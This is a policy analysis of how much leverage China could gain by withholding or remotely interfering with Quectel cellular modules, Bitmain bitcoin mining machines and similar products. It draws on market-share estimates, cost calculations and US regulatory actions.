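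The United States could exploit Quectel's dependence on Qualcomm by forbidding Qualcomm to supply it, as it exploited Huawei's dependence on American suppliers. The ban would hurt Quectel most in Western markets and have little effect on its sales of cheap modules that use Chinese chips. It would also deprive American device makers of the modules they now buy, which is the harm Charles Parton fears from China. Washington would have more reason to keep the ban as a response to a Chinese embargo than to impose it first.

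It matters more to buyers that Quectel's competitors can get the same chips, and at about the same price, according to Parton. If Quectel stopped deliveries, Qualcomm could sell its chips to those competitors instead. Buyers of cheap modules are more exposed, because China could withhold the modem chips as well as the modules.

### How much of the market Chinese firms hold

Estimates of the Chinese share range from 59% to about 90%, largely because analysts count different things. 中财网's *移远通信端侧AI放量 车载模组份额升至41%* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, puts Quectel at 41% of world shipments in the second quarter of 2026, up six points in a year. RFID世界网's *Cat 1 bis出货暴增45%！中国通信模组厂商横扫全球前五* (2026) cites IoT Analytics' count for the first half of 2026, in which the five largest suppliers were all Chinese: Quectel, China Mobile, Lierda, Fibocom and Sunsea. WireScreen's *The Module Wars* (2026),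 a briefing from a company that sells supply-chain data, combines several counts and calls its shares approximate.

| Source | What it counts | Quectel | Chinese firms together |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Threat from Chinese cellular (IoT) Module Companies* | World shipments | not given | 69% |
| WireScreen | World shipments, late 2025 for the Chinese total | 40–45% | 71% |
| ABI Research | World shipments, published April 2025 | 42% | 80% |
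| IoT Business News | World market in 2025 without cars, PCs and broadband equipment | not given | about 90% |
| IoT Analytics | World revenue in 2025 | 34% | at least 65% |
| 中财网 | World shipments, second quarter of 2026 | 41% | not given |
| RFID世界网 | Shipments outside China, first half of 2026 | 38% | 59% |

Excluding cars raises the Chinese share of the module market, because non-Chinese companies are strongest in cars. Chinese firms supplied only 34% of the modules built into vehicles in the first half of 2026, up from about 28%. Measuring by revenue instead of units lowers the Chinese share, because Western firms sell fewer but more expensive modules.

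The best figure for judging an embargo is Chinese suppliers' 59% share of the market outside China, since China is unlikely to withhold modules from its own power companies. China Mobile and Lierda rank second and third in the world but sell mainly at home. Still, Chinese suppliers' share outside China was only about 35% in 2018, and Quectel's was 13%.

IoT Analytics' unit shares for early 2025, which IoT Business News published, are detailed enough for a concentration index. Quectel had 40%, China Mobile 15%, Fibocom 8%, Sunsea 5% and the Western company Telit Cinterion 4%:

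40² + 15² + 8² + 5² + 4² = 1,930

The remaining 28% belongs to firms with at most 4% each, so they add at most 112 to the index. That puts the index between 1,930 and about 2,040, slightly above the American antitrust threshold of 1,800. The same calculation with IoT Analytics' revenue shares for 2025 gives 1,526 to 1,676, below the threshold.

The index is very different when calculated by country. It is about 5,270 using WireScreen's figures (China 71%, the United States 10%, Europe and others 8%, Japan 7%, India and other emerging producers 4%).

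Chip supply is even more concentrated than module supply when counted by company. Qualcomm's 73% share of revenue contributes 5,329 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and the other suppliers bring the total to about 5,500, more than three times the figure for module makers. By revenue, Qualcomm looks more like this industry's chokepoint than Quectel does.

### How Chinese firms took the market

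In 2019, Chinese vendors led the world in both cellular module shipments and revenue for the first time. Western firms had 27% of shipments and 40% of revenue that year, according to ABI Research's *China takes the lead in Worldwide Cellular M2M Module Shipments and Revenue*.

The Chinese government wanted its module makers to succeed. According to FDD, its industry ministry called modules a "strategic high ground", and the State Council made the internet of things a priority in a five-year plan. But nobody seems to have worked out how much support the module makers received, and estimates of their price advantage vary widely. Parton's manufacturer put it at about 20%. WireScreen gives 30–50%, but as an illustration rather than a measurement.

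FDD also cites estimates that Quectel sells at 15 to 20% below the cost of production. Those estimates are hard to reconcile with ABI Research's *Survival of the Fittest*, which says Quectel aims for market share rather than profit but has historically averaged a 3% margin. Unless the estimates apply only to some products, Quectel would lose 18 to 25 cents on each dollar of sales and would need subsidies or other income worth at least a fifth of its sales to report a 3% profit.

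The low prices also have ordinary commercial causes. According to the analyst firm Berg Insight, cited in Computer Weekly, China's largest suppliers benefit from the scale of their home market. Some of that demand comes from regulation, as China now requires satellite tracking on new electric scooters, and manufacturers ship 60 to 65 million of them a year. Competition among 35 Chinese vendors also drives prices down. ABI Research adds that Chinese companies have worked hard on quality and customer service, so buyers often choose on price between suppliers they otherwise consider equal.

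ABI Research also found that Chinese vendors earn higher margins abroad than at home. This is evidence against the idea that they sell abroad at a loss to bankrupt foreign rivals, although subsidies could make both margins possible.

The cost of the modem chip suggests how much Chinese module makers must save elsewhere. If a Western module sells for $10 and contains a $6 chip, its maker has $4 left for memory, assembly, engineering and profit. A Chinese competitor that pays the same for the chip and charges $8 has only $2. Scale might explain much of that difference, because a company that sells more modules can spread its design and certification costs over more units.

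Parton expects such prices to drive out the remaining competitors, and some have left. The Canadian company Sierra Wireless sold its car-module business to Rolling Wireless, of Luxembourg, in 2020, and Fibocom bought Rolling Wireless in 2023. Another competitor, u-blox, had only 1.2% of world shipments when it left, and the Irish firm Trasna bought its module business and designs in June 2025.

Telit Cinterion fell out of the top five between early 2025 and the first half of 2026, but it still leads the suppliers outside China, and its shipments grew by a double-digit percentage in the first quarter of 2026, according to RFID世界网's *通信巨头，模组出货量大涨26%！* (2026). Techno Systems Research expects non-Chinese vendors to keep a small but stable business with Western governments and infrastructure companies, which would leave buyers a more expensive alternative.

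### What one device maker would have to do

Suppose a company makes smart meters with Quectel modules and wants to switch to Telit Cinterion. It would first choose a module that works on the same networks. If that module had a different shape or different connections, engineers would have to redraw the circuit board, adapt the meter's software and test the radio again. Telit Cinterion keeps shape and connections the same within each of its product families, which makes it easy to switch between its own modules but doesn't help a Quectel customer.

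Radio regulators then have to approve the new meter, and mobile operators may want to test it on their networks. Since August 2025 the European Union has also required connected radio equipment to meet cybersecurity rules. In the United States, AT&T planned to stop certifying new 4G devices and modules by 2025, according to IoT Business News. A meter maker that relied on AT&T might have to move to 5G just to replace a 4G module.

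WireScreen estimates that switching module suppliers takes 12 to 18 months. It has a commercial interest in the estimate because it sells services to companies that have to switch, but the range is plausible for a product that needs a new board and new approvals.

In a hypothetical example, the company sells 200,000 meters a year for $100 each and pays $10 for each Chinese module. (The world average in 2025 was about $9, based on Berg Insight's figures.) If Chinese modules are 20% cheaper than Western ones, a Western module costs $12.50, which adds $500,000 a year. If they are 50% cheaper, a Western module costs $20, which adds $2 million a year. Redesign and certification might add a one-time cost of $600,000. Switching would therefore cost between $1.1 million and $2.6 million in the first year, on sales of $20 million.

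An unexpected cut-off would cost the company much more. If it had six months of modules in stock and needed 15 months to switch, it would have no meters to sell for nine months and lose $15 million in sales. Quectel would lose a customer worth $2 million a year. Carmakers had a similar problem in 2025 with cheap chips from Nexperia, a Dutch company with a large factory in China.

The company could avoid most of this by certifying a second design in advance. It would not have to use the second module in many meters, or perhaps in any, as long as its supplier could deliver enough in an emergency.

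Meters already in people's homes would keep working, so a power company would replace them early only if it feared what the manufacturer could do through the modules. If the meter company has sold a million of them, replacing them all would cost $150 million, at $100 for each new meter and $50 for each visit. Waiting for the old meters to wear out would be cheap but could take many years, since China Money Network says projects of this kind can run for 10 to 15 years.

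### When everyone has to switch

A single meter company can switch without straining other suppliers, but if China stopped all module exports, the companies that now supply 41% of the market outside China would have to make about 2.4 times as many modules. The largest gap in the evidence is how fast they could do so. WireScreen thinks a lack of trusted capacity would slow replacement, because Telit Cinterion and the American company Semtech together make less than 10% of the world's modules.

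Developing a range of modules is probably harder than building a factory to make them. Eagle Electronics opened its plant in Ohio in December 2024 with $14 million in funding, roughly a thousandth of what an advanced chip factory costs. But it had Quectel's designs and planned for about 30 Quectel employees to spend two months training its staff. A company without such help would have to expand its own range of modules, and Parton says established module makers have spent tens of millions of dollars a year on research.

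An embargo against the United States alone would be much weaker. ABI Research says 16% of modules go into devices for use there, while non-Chinese firms make about 29% of the world's modules, according to WireScreen. Those firms could send more of their output to American buyers if customers elsewhere bought Chinese modules instead. The available modules wouldn't match American needs exactly, because a module for a car can't simply go into a payment terminal, but American buyers would be competing for existing products.

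Device makers also stockpiled modules during the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022, buying far more than they needed because one missing part could halt production. ABI Research found that they were still using up the surplus in 2024, when some vendors' module business was down by as much as half from the year before. Modules are small and cheap, so a company can stock enough to cover a long delay without tying up much money, though the stock can become obsolete if the supplier brings out a new version.

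A memory chip shortage in 2026 was a milder test. RFID世界网 reports that delivery times for some modules nearly doubled and customers ordered early or looked for extra stock, yet average module prices rose only about 2.5% in the first half of the year. An embargo could be much harsher, because manufacturers could still get most of the parts they needed during the shortage.

China could easily afford to lose the sales. Berg Insight valued the world market for cellular modules, excluding those in cars, at $5.6 billion in 2025. Quectel and Fibocom would suffer far more than the Chinese economy, especially since their foreign sales are more profitable than their domestic ones. Foreign governments therefore can't count on the lost revenue to deter China from an embargo. Retaliation and the loss of customers' trust would be bigger worries for China, since foreign device makers would want a second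 supplier afterwards.

### What American restrictions have changed

The United States has given buyers several reasons to leave Quectel but has not cut off their supply. In January 2025 the Defense Department put the company on its list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list after a section of a 2021 defence law. The listing does not prevent ordinary American companies from buying Quectel's products.

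Quectel (2026) sued the Department of Defense in a federal court in Washington on 11 May 2026, saying its technology is purely civilian and that it had repeatedly tried to correct errors in the department's decision. Less than a month later, the department kept Quectel on its list of Chinese military companies. The *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives a single reason, that Quectel is "indirectly affiliated" with China's industry ministry. For many other companies, but not for Quectel, the notice adds that they contribute to China's merging of civilian and military technology. China Mobile is also on the list, as a state-owned company, but Fibocom is not.

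Buyers reacted cautiously. A senior executive at a Western competitor told IoT Analytics in early 2025 that customers were reviewing their suppliers and asking about designs that could accept either of two modules. Several were considering redesigns, but none had completed a major change, and the higher price of Western modules deterred many. Quectel's shipments that quarter were 31% higher than a year earlier, and its global share was still rising in mid-2026.

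This is probably because most buyers had no pressing reason to pay more, though it could also mean that they cannot switch. A company that sells nothing to the Pentagon gains little by leaving Quectel while Quectel keeps delivering. Quectel could also have lost American customers while growing elsewhere, which worldwide figures would not show.

Section 805 of a defence law passed in December 2023 puts more pressure on buyers. Since 30 June 2026 it has barred the Pentagon from buying modules directly from companies on the 1260H list, according to WireScreen. From 30 June 2027 it also covers devices from contractors, though lawyers disagree about how far an exemption for components weakens that part. The ban doesn't apply to Fibocom, which is not on the list. The ban took effect too late to have affected the market figures for the first half of 2026.

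Congress gave buyers two and a half years before the first deadline and another year before the second. The Commerce Department also gave carmakers time, delaying its connected-vehicle ban on Chinese connectivity hardware until after 2029, according to *The Threat from Chinese cellular (IoT) Module Companies*. Regulators apparently believe whole industries need several years to change suppliers in an orderly way, longer than WireScreen estimates for a single transition.

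The strictest measures would come from the FCC, which must approve almost every new radio device. In October 2025 it stopped authorising devices that contain a modular transmitter (a self-contained radio, such as a cellular module) if the transmitter is on the Covered List. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) extended this in July 2026 to other "logic-bearing" hardware, such as processors. Where the FCC would refuse a listed company's device, it now also refuses another manufacturer's device that contains the listed company's chip.

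Quectel and Fibocom are not on the Covered List. If they were, these rules would make it very hard to sell new American products with their modules. WireScreen found neither company on the list in July 2026, and *Covered List Roundup*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, mentions no entry for modules in its account of the list on 27 October. The FCC can add a company only after a national security agency has made a formal finding against it. In July the FCC declined to ban components from every company under a foreign adversary's control, saying it lacked the evidence to support such a rule.

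Quectel and Fibocom can get approval for new products. 证券时报's *广和通Cat.M模组MQ771-GL通过CE、FCC认证* reports that Fibocom's small LTE-M module passed FCC certification. A Quectel Wi-Fi module with a Morse Micro chip has also passed.

The component rule took effect on 13 October 2026, and the FCC used it nine days later against a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter. Smalley (2026), in *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*, reports that both contained chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. The rule may soon affect modules too, because HiSilicon has an early lead in chips for RedCap, a simpler and cheaper form of 5G. The United States will need RedCap modules first because its operators are giving up 4G. Quectel could still sell RedCap modules to Americans, but probably not with HiSilicon's chips.

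Adding Quectel to the FCC's Covered List would affect new designs long before it affected devices already in use. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains that companies may normally keep selling a device the FCC approved before a listing, but need fresh approval for a new model. Since October 2025, the FCC has also had a procedure for stopping further imports of already approved devices while letting owners keep using them.

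The FCC's listing of foreign-made routers in March 2026 shows how difficult a sudden ban can be. The FCC had to waive its rules so that owners could keep receiving security updates. From May it also let some manufacturers change parts in routers it had already approved, because of what it called "unavoidable supply-chain shortages". A sudden ban on Chinese modules might need similar exceptions.

### Chinese designs under other names

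Some modules that look like alternatives to Quectel's are Quectel designs. Eagle, for example, makes its modules under licence from Quectel. Parton calls Eagle a joint venture, but its chief executive, TJ Dembinski, told IoT Analytics that Eagle is "a fully independent company" and that Quectel's designs are "just the beginning". Eagle says the security firm Finite State independently checks its software. Parton doubts how independent the checks are, because Finite State's founder sits on Eagle's board.

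Quectel set up another company, NetPrisma, in Washington state in 2023. Wireless Mobility, which describes itself as entirely German-owned, took it over in June 2025. Four of the five leaders on Wireless Mobility's website came from Quectel, Parton found, and its privacy policy names Quectel as an affiliate with which it may share customers' data. Wireless Mobility's chief executive, Norbert Muhrer, was Quectel's president until May 2025 and presents his new company as a trusted Western supplier for customers with geopolitical and security concerns. Ikotek, a San Diego company that Quectel also founded, is more open about the connection, and its senior staff have called Quectel their parent company.

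Parton's worry about firmware updates applies to all these companies, but they may protect buyers against an embargo better than he suggests. If China ordered Quectel to stop exporting, Eagle would still have a factory, trained workers and working designs, and could keep buying modem chips from Qualcomm. It would gradually fall behind without new designs, and it might struggle to fix faults if it lacked the full source code. China could also try to use its export control law to stop Quectel from handing over more technology. But Eagle could probably keep making its current models long enough for customers to redesign their products.

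A company that only sells modules from Quectel's own factories would not reduce a buyer's dependence on Quectel. Buyers who want a second supplier therefore need to know who makes the module and who owns the design, which they can't learn from the label.

### Evidence that would settle the question

China does not appear to have withheld cellular modules from any country so far. The strongest claims about its leverage over module buyers therefore rest on comparisons with rare earths.

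Section 805 should provide better evidence after June 2027, when contractors must comply. If most of them replace their modules within 18 months at modest cost, Quectel's market share will look much less threatening. If they ask for exemptions because Western suppliers can't deliver, Parton will have a stronger case. Putting Quectel on the Covered List would be a harder test, since it would affect companies that sell nothing to the Pentagon.

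Governments could already ask power companies and device makers how many months of modules they have in stock and whether they have certified a second design. They could also place a large trial order with Telit Cinterion or Semtech to see how long delivery takes. If deliveries were slow, paying suppliers to keep spare capacity might cost much less than replacing millions of meters that still work.

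## Bitcoin mining machines and what withholding them would do

Bitcoin mining machines have the most concentrated supply of the three products. One Chinese company, Bitmain, made about four-fifths of the machines in a large 2024 survey of mining companies. Even so, China probably has much less leverage here than with cellular modules, because existing machines would keep running and bitcoin would keep working if it cut off supply. The losses would fall mainly on mining companies, some of which are already finding other uses for their electricity.

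### Hashes, chips and difficulty

A mining machine runs bitcoin's hash function, SHA-256, on a summary of the next batch of transactions (a block), a fingerprint of the previous block and an arbitrary number called a nonce. If the output is above a set threshold, the machine changes the nonce and tries again. The smallest change to the input gives a completely different output, so there is no better method than trial and error. At the end of 2024, a valid block took about 480 sextillion attempts on average, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025). The first miner to find a valid block now receives 3.125 new bitcoin plus transaction fees.

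People first mined bitcoin on ordinary computers, then on graphics chips from 2010 and single-purpose chips from 2013. Single-purpose chips use far less electricity per hash. Electricity makes up more than 80% of mining companies' cash operating costs, so buyers compare machines by joules per terahash (a trillion hashes). Bitmain's Antminer S21 XP draws 3,645 watts to compute 270 terahashes a second, or 13.5 joules per terahash. Bitmain's older S19K Pro uses 23 joules per terahash.

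Adding mining machines increases bitcoin production only briefly. Every 2,016 blocks, which should take two weeks at ten minutes each, bitcoin's software adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle miners solve, based on how long those blocks took. In early November 2026 blocks were arriving about every 11 minutes, so on 14 November the difficulty fell by 9.13%. Blocks then came every 9 minutes 18 seconds, and on 27 November the difficulty rose by 7.61%, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026). A company that buys faster machines therefore gets a bigger share of a nearly fixed total reward, leaving less for every other mining company worldwide.

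### Bitmain's share

The best figures on manufacturers come from the Cambridge survey, which 49 mining companies completed between June and September 2024. Together they ran 48% of the world's hashrate, the number of hashes that all mining machines compute per second. Forty-six of them named the manufacturers of their machines. Weighted by hashrate, Bitmain made 82.0% of those machines, MicroBT 15.0%, Canaan 2.1% and other manufacturers 0.9%.

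These are shares of the machines that companies were running, some several years old, not of that year's sales. The sample also leans heavily towards the United States, where respondents did 75.4% of their mining, while another estimate cited in the survey puts the American share of world mining at 36%. If Russian companies prefer MicroBT, for example, the survey would overstate Bitmain's share.

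The concentration index by company is:

82² + 15² + 2.1² ≈ 6,950

If all three count as Chinese, the index by country is at least 99.1², or about 9,820, close to a complete monopoly. The figure for cellular modules was about 5,270.

Later estimates are similar. In a letter to the Commerce Department (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren cites a February 2025 Bloomberg report to say that Bitmain alone controls 90% of the market. *Chinese Dominance in Bitcoin Mining Poses a National Security Threat* puts the three firms' share of 2025 production at more than 95%.

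### When an old machine stops paying

Mining companies measure their revenue by hashprice, which is what they can expect to earn in a day from one petahash (a thousand terahashes) per second. CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained* gives the formula:

hashprice = bitcoin paid out per day × price of bitcoin ÷ world hashrate

On 30 November 2026, the network had paid miners about 453 bitcoin over the latest 144 blocks, roughly a day's worth. One bitcoin cost $58,918 and the hashrate was about 1,038,000 petahashes per second, so hashprice, the daily revenue per petahash per second, was about $25.70. By 6 December, hashprice had dropped to $19.04, a record low, according to Belov's *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (2026).

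The electricity bill for the same amount of computing is also easy to work out:

daily power bill = 24 × joules per terahash × price per kilowatt-hour

The comparison below of the two Bitmain machines assumes electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a little above the Cambridge survey's median of 4.5 cents. All dollar figures are per petahash per second per day. The $55 hashprice is the average for the third quarter of 2025 in TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025).

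| Machine | Joules per terahash | Power bill | Left over at $55 (mid-2025) | Left over at $25.93 (29 November 2026) | Left over at $19.04 (6 December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S21 XP | 13.5 | $16.20 | $38.80 | $9.73 | $2.84 |
| S19K Pro | 23 | $27.60 | $27.40 | −$1.67 | −$8.56 |

The S19K Pro went from a healthy profit margin to a loss in little more than a year, without an embargo. The main cause was a fall in the price of bitcoin, which had been around $110,000 in early November 2025. Competition from new machines contributed little, since the world's hashrate was already about a million petahashes per second in September 2025.

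Suppose Chinese manufacturers stop supplying one country, whose mining companies run only S21 XPs and pay 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity. The machines' earnings would fall only as companies elsewhere install new ones and difficulty rises. If bitcoin's price stays the same and the world's hashrate grows by 20% a year, an S21 XP that starts at a hashprice of $55 would cover its power bill for almost seven years. Starting at $19.04, it would do so for about 11 months.

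Bitcoin's rules could shorten the first of those periods considerably. The number of new bitcoin paid per block halves about every four years, and CoinLab estimates that the next halving will come in April 2028. With that halving included, a machine that started at $55 in mid-2025 would last about three years. Most companies in other countries would have the same problem on the day of the halving, however new their machines were.

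The 11 months are probably too short, because few companies would add machines at current revenue. An S21 XP cost about $6,900 in November 2025, at the price per terahash in Farahani's *Hashrate Index Roundup (November 3, 2025)*. With revenue at $55, it would have paid for itself in 22 months. At $19.04, it earns 77 cents a day after electricity and would take about 25 years to pay for itself, so an embargo that kept a company from buying one would save the company money.

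Companies that were cut off would also have ways to cope. The S19K Pro still earns enough to pay for its power where electricity costs less than about 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, so its owner could move it somewhere with cheaper power or sell it to someone there. About three-quarters of the companies that answered the Cambridge question on retired machines said they reuse, sell or donate them. Buyers in the embargoed country could bid for used machines too, if they found sellers abroad willing to ignore Bitmain's wishes.

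### Why bitcoin would keep running

Even a sudden shutdown of many machines would do only temporary damage to the network. Suppose one country had 40% of the world's hashrate and lost it all just after a difficulty reset. Blocks would arrive about every 17 minutes instead of every ten, so payments would take longer to confirm. After about 23 days, the network would complete the 2,016 blocks between resets, difficulty would fall by 40%, and blocks would return to their normal pace. Mining companies elsewhere would then earn two-thirds more per hash.

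Something like this happened in 2021, when China, then the main centre of mining, clamped down on it. The hashrate fell sharply but ended the year 18% higher than it began, according to Cambridge Judge Business School.

A manufacturer could threaten the network more seriously by running its machines itself than by refusing to sell them to one country. Anyone with more than half the hashrate could block other people's transactions or reverse their own recent payments. TheEnergyMag (2025) reported in September that orders had slowed and that Bitmain and Bitdeer, a rival based in Singapore, were running their unsold machines.

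Reaching half of the hashrate would be very expensive. Cambridge estimates that supplying half of the hashrate running in late 2024 would take 1.74 million machines, which would cost $11 billion and need 6.1 gigawatts of power. A newcomer who leaves everyone else's machines running would have to match their entire hashrate. At the November 2026 hashrate, that would take about 3.8 million S21 XPs, which would cost about $27 billion at late-2025 prices and need 14 gigawatts. If the attack destroyed confidence in bitcoin, the machines would be nearly worthless, since they can do nothing else.

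### The customs holds of 2024 and 2025

The best test of an actual interruption came from the American government rather than China. In autumn 2024, US Customs and Border Protection began holding Bitmain's S21 and T21 machines at ports. Seven mining companies told the trade publication Blockspace that customs was acting at the FCC's request, according to No BS Bitcoin's *Bitmain Antminer Units Halted at U.S. Customs for Months*. Some shipments had already waited nearly two months. Blockspace's sources said the agencies were not targeting MicroBT or Canaan.

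Shipments were still delayed in February 2025 (CryptoSlate, *US customs reportedly stalling Bitcoin miner shipments amid crackdown*). In early March, Taras Kulyk, the head of the hardware company Synteq Digital, told Reuters that customs had released "thousands of mining rigs" (TheEnergyMag, *US Customs Begins Releasing Detained Bitcoin Miner Shipments*, 2025). Ethan Vera of the mining services company Luxor Technology said these were still a minority of the machines held (The Standard, *US authorities begin releasing some seized cryptocurrency miners, industry executives say*). There is no reliable public count of the machines customs held.

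Bitcoin News reports that the suspected reason for the holds was the CV1835, a chip in the control boards of some Bitmain machines. It came from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with close ties to Bitmain. The chip can't be the whole explanation, because the United States didn't add Sophgo to its Entity List until January 2025, months after the holds began. The list also doesn't forbid Americans to import machines with Sophgo chips. It requires a licence for the foreign organisations it names to receive American goods or technology.

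Mining companies lost income because of the holds and, according to ForkLog, faced high storage bills. At the hashprice of mid-2025, a two-month customs hold on an S21 XP would have cost its owner about $630 in income after electricity, or 9% of the machine's price. Losses at that rate would hurt a company waiting for thousands of machines but would rarely put it out of business.

The world's hashrate meanwhile rose from 796,000 petahashes per second at the end of 2024 to 1 million in September 2025. The customs holds barely show in these figures, even though they affected the newest models from Bitmain, the dominant manufacturer, in the country with the most mining. This doesn't prove that a Chinese embargo would be harmless, because customs held only some of Bitmain's machines and companies could still buy from MicroBT.

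### American factories and rival designs

Buyers of mining machines had gained bargaining power by the end of 2025. Bitmain was cutting its prices, and TheEnergyMag's *From Exahash to Gigawatt* (2026) describes the first bull market in which buyers had more bargaining power than sellers. Bitdeer and the American company Auradine had released machines with efficiencies in the low teens of joules per terahash, about the same as Bitmain's. The Cambridge survey also mentions Proto, another newcomer, which had large advance orders.

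Despite this, Chinese firms still dominated the market. Auradine had less than 1% of the hashrate in the 2024 survey, and the estimate of more than 95% for the three Chinese firms is from 2025. Even a rival with a good design has to pay for large orders of chips before it can sell any machines, which is risky when even Bitmain is cutting its prices. The low prices that protect buyers today may leave them with fewer suppliers later, as Charles Parton fears will happen with cellular modules.

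Chinese manufacturers are also moving some production to the United States. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Bitmain planned an American factory, and according to TheMinerMag's *July August 2025 Report* (2025), Canaan would supply the mining company Cipher from a US facility. An American factory could help a buyer avoid tariffs and perhaps customs delays. But a factory that only assembled machines around Bitmain's chips would do little against an embargo, because it would have to stop production once the chips stopped arriving.

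### Bitmain's own supplier, and Sophgo

Bitmain designs its chips but has other companies make them. By 2024 the most advanced mining chips used a 3-nanometre process, which very few factories can offer, and Bitmain has long relied on TSMC. Bitmain's competitors also need space in those factories. If China stopped exports of mining machines, the United States could respond by using the foreign direct product rule to forbid TSMC from making Bitmain's chips. Bitmain would soon have no new machines to withhold, and TSMC could use the capacity for other customers.

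The US government has already done this to Sophgo. Bitmain co-founder and chair Micree Zhan founded Sophgo in 2019 and reportedly still owned more than 20% of it indirectly in October 2024, according to Data Center Dynamics. Sophgo designs other kinds of chips, including AI processors, and was also a TSMC customer.

In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend AI processors and found a chip made by TSMC. American export controls were supposed to prevent this, because Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019. TSMC found that the chip matched one Sophgo had ordered. It stopped supplying Sophgo and alerted the American and Taiwanese authorities, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't set to ban Huawei intermediary Sophgo over AI chip supplies*.

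The South China Morning Post's *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor* reports that Sophgo denied having any "direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei". Tom's Hardware treats Sophgo as Huawei's intermediary and says it ordered a Huawei design. The US government was more careful in public. It wrote in its rule that Sophgo and related companies "pose a risk of diversion to Huawei", but did not say that they knowingly supplied it. The match is strong evidence that chips made for Sophgo ended up with Huawei, but it doesn't show who arranged this.

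In November 2024 the US government ordered TSMC to halt shipments of certain advanced chips, according to techpartner.news' *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor*. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) named 16 companies, 14 in China and two in Singapore, most of them called Sophgo or something similar. They now need a licence for anything covered by American export law, and the government presumes it will refuse. The rule expressly covers foreign-made products, so it applies to chips made in Taiwan. A second rule, which the bureau announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025), was meant to make chip factories check their customers more thoroughly.

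The case exposed a weakness in American control over AI chips, which depended on TSMC recognising Huawei's orders even when another company placed them. A chip designer linked to the world's largest maker of mining machines may have seemed an ordinary customer for advanced chips.

The January rule did not name Bitmain. In a March 2026 letter, Warren asked the Commerce Department what more it would do about the company. The federal government had also investigated whether Bitmain's machines could be controlled remotely. Cutting Bitmain off from TSMC would punish it severely, but American mining companies would lose their main supplier, just as they would in a Chinese embargo.

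### Whom a cut-off would hurt

At the hashprice of 6 December 2026, mining companies worldwide earn about $20 million a day, or $7 billion a year. If the United States has 36% to 75% of mining, its companies earn $2.6 billion to $5.4 billion of that, and they spend most of it on electricity. An embargo on new machines would slowly reduce this income without ending it. The loss would be tiny for the American economy, and hardly a reason to change policy on Taiwan or tariffs.

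Withholding machines would matter a great deal to the mining companies themselves. The median large public mining company had total costs of about $44 per petahash per second per day in the third quarter of 2025, so at revenue of $19 many have no margin. Some are already moving out of mining. The investment firm VanEck, which holds bitcoin, reports in *Mid-May 2026 Bitcoin ChainCheck* (2026) that the 11 largest American public mining companies reduced their hashrate in early 2026 as they moved electricity to AI data centres on leases of 10 to 15 years. A company that can lease out its power has less reason to fear that Bitmain will stop selling to it. VanEck expects state-owned mining operations to replace such companies. A small country that earned much of its public revenue from mining would be more vulnerable than the United States.

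A ban on sales to the United States would also hurt Bitmain. China's 2021 clampdown on bitcoin mining left Chinese makers of mining machines with a much smaller home market, so they depend on foreign customers far more than Quectel does. The ban would take away what is probably their largest market when there are not enough buyers elsewhere.

Bitmain's terms show how much it wants American customers. It supplied hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of machines to American Bitcoin, a mining company that President Trump's son Eric co-founded, in return for pledged bitcoin instead of cash. According to Warren's letter, some industry experts considered the deal "distinctly generous". Bitmain has made similar deals with others, including the mining company HIVE, which pledged bitcoin for its machines in 2025 with an option to buy the coins back, according to TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025).

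Warren sees the deal with American Bitcoin as a conflict of interest that could protect Bitmain from American regulators. The deal could also give China a narrow kind of leverage over American Bitcoin, whose owners include the president's family. Refusing machines or credit to that one company would cost Bitmain little and leave the rest of its American business intact. There is no public evidence that China has tried this, and American Bitcoin could buy from MicroBT or Auradine, though perhaps on worse terms.

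## Remote access to devices already sold

Withholding new modules or miners would give China limited leverage, but Chinese companies might be able to interfere with those they have already sold. If one of them could stop a port's cranes with a software update, the port would face immediate disruption even if it could buy replacements within a year. Makers of tractors, buses and solar equipment can access their products remotely after selling them, and some have used that access to disable them. There is much less evidence that makers of cellular modules, bitcoin miners or AI chips could disable their products without the owner's help.

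### How over-the-air updates work

An over-the-air update replaces a device's firmware without anyone visiting the device. The manufacturer writes a new version and signs it by attaching a code that only someone with the manufacturer's secret key can produce. The device downloads the file from a server over a mobile network or the internet and checks the signature against a key stored inside the device. If the signature is genuine, the device installs the new version and restarts.

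The signature on an update stops outsiders from installing their own, but it does not protect the owner from the manufacturer, or from a government that can order the manufacturer to sign an update. Owners usually receive updates as machine code, which is hard to read, so they can't easily tell what an update will do.

Several companies may share the work of updating a device. In a smart meter, Quectel might write and sign the module's firmware, while the meter company writes the meter's own software and sends out updates to both. Quectel could then put harmful code in an update, but the meter company would have to distribute it, knowingly or not, unless Quectel's own server could reach the modules directly.

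A manufacturer that can stop a device may not want to. *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026), the Norwegian transport ministry's consultation paper on buying buses, says the supplier of any modern bus might be able to affect how it runs, whichever country it comes from. But the ministry considers it unlikely that Chinese actors would launch cyberattacks on Chinese vehicle brands.

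The evidence that China prepares for sabotage in general is stronger. Charles Parton cites Volt Typhoon, a campaign in which Chinese hackers spent five years mapping American infrastructure and planting malicious code for use in a crisis. American agencies still warn that state-sponsored hackers are positioning themselves in infrastructure networks for future attacks, according to WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026). Volt Typhoon is good evidence of what China might want to do in a war, but its hackers broke in from outside, so it doesn't show that China would use Quectel to do it.

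### Quectel's answer to its critics

In a 2023 letter to the FCC, the House select committee made much the same case about remote shutdown as FDD did later. Quectel replied that device makers manage and control firmware updates, and that it has no access to their data.

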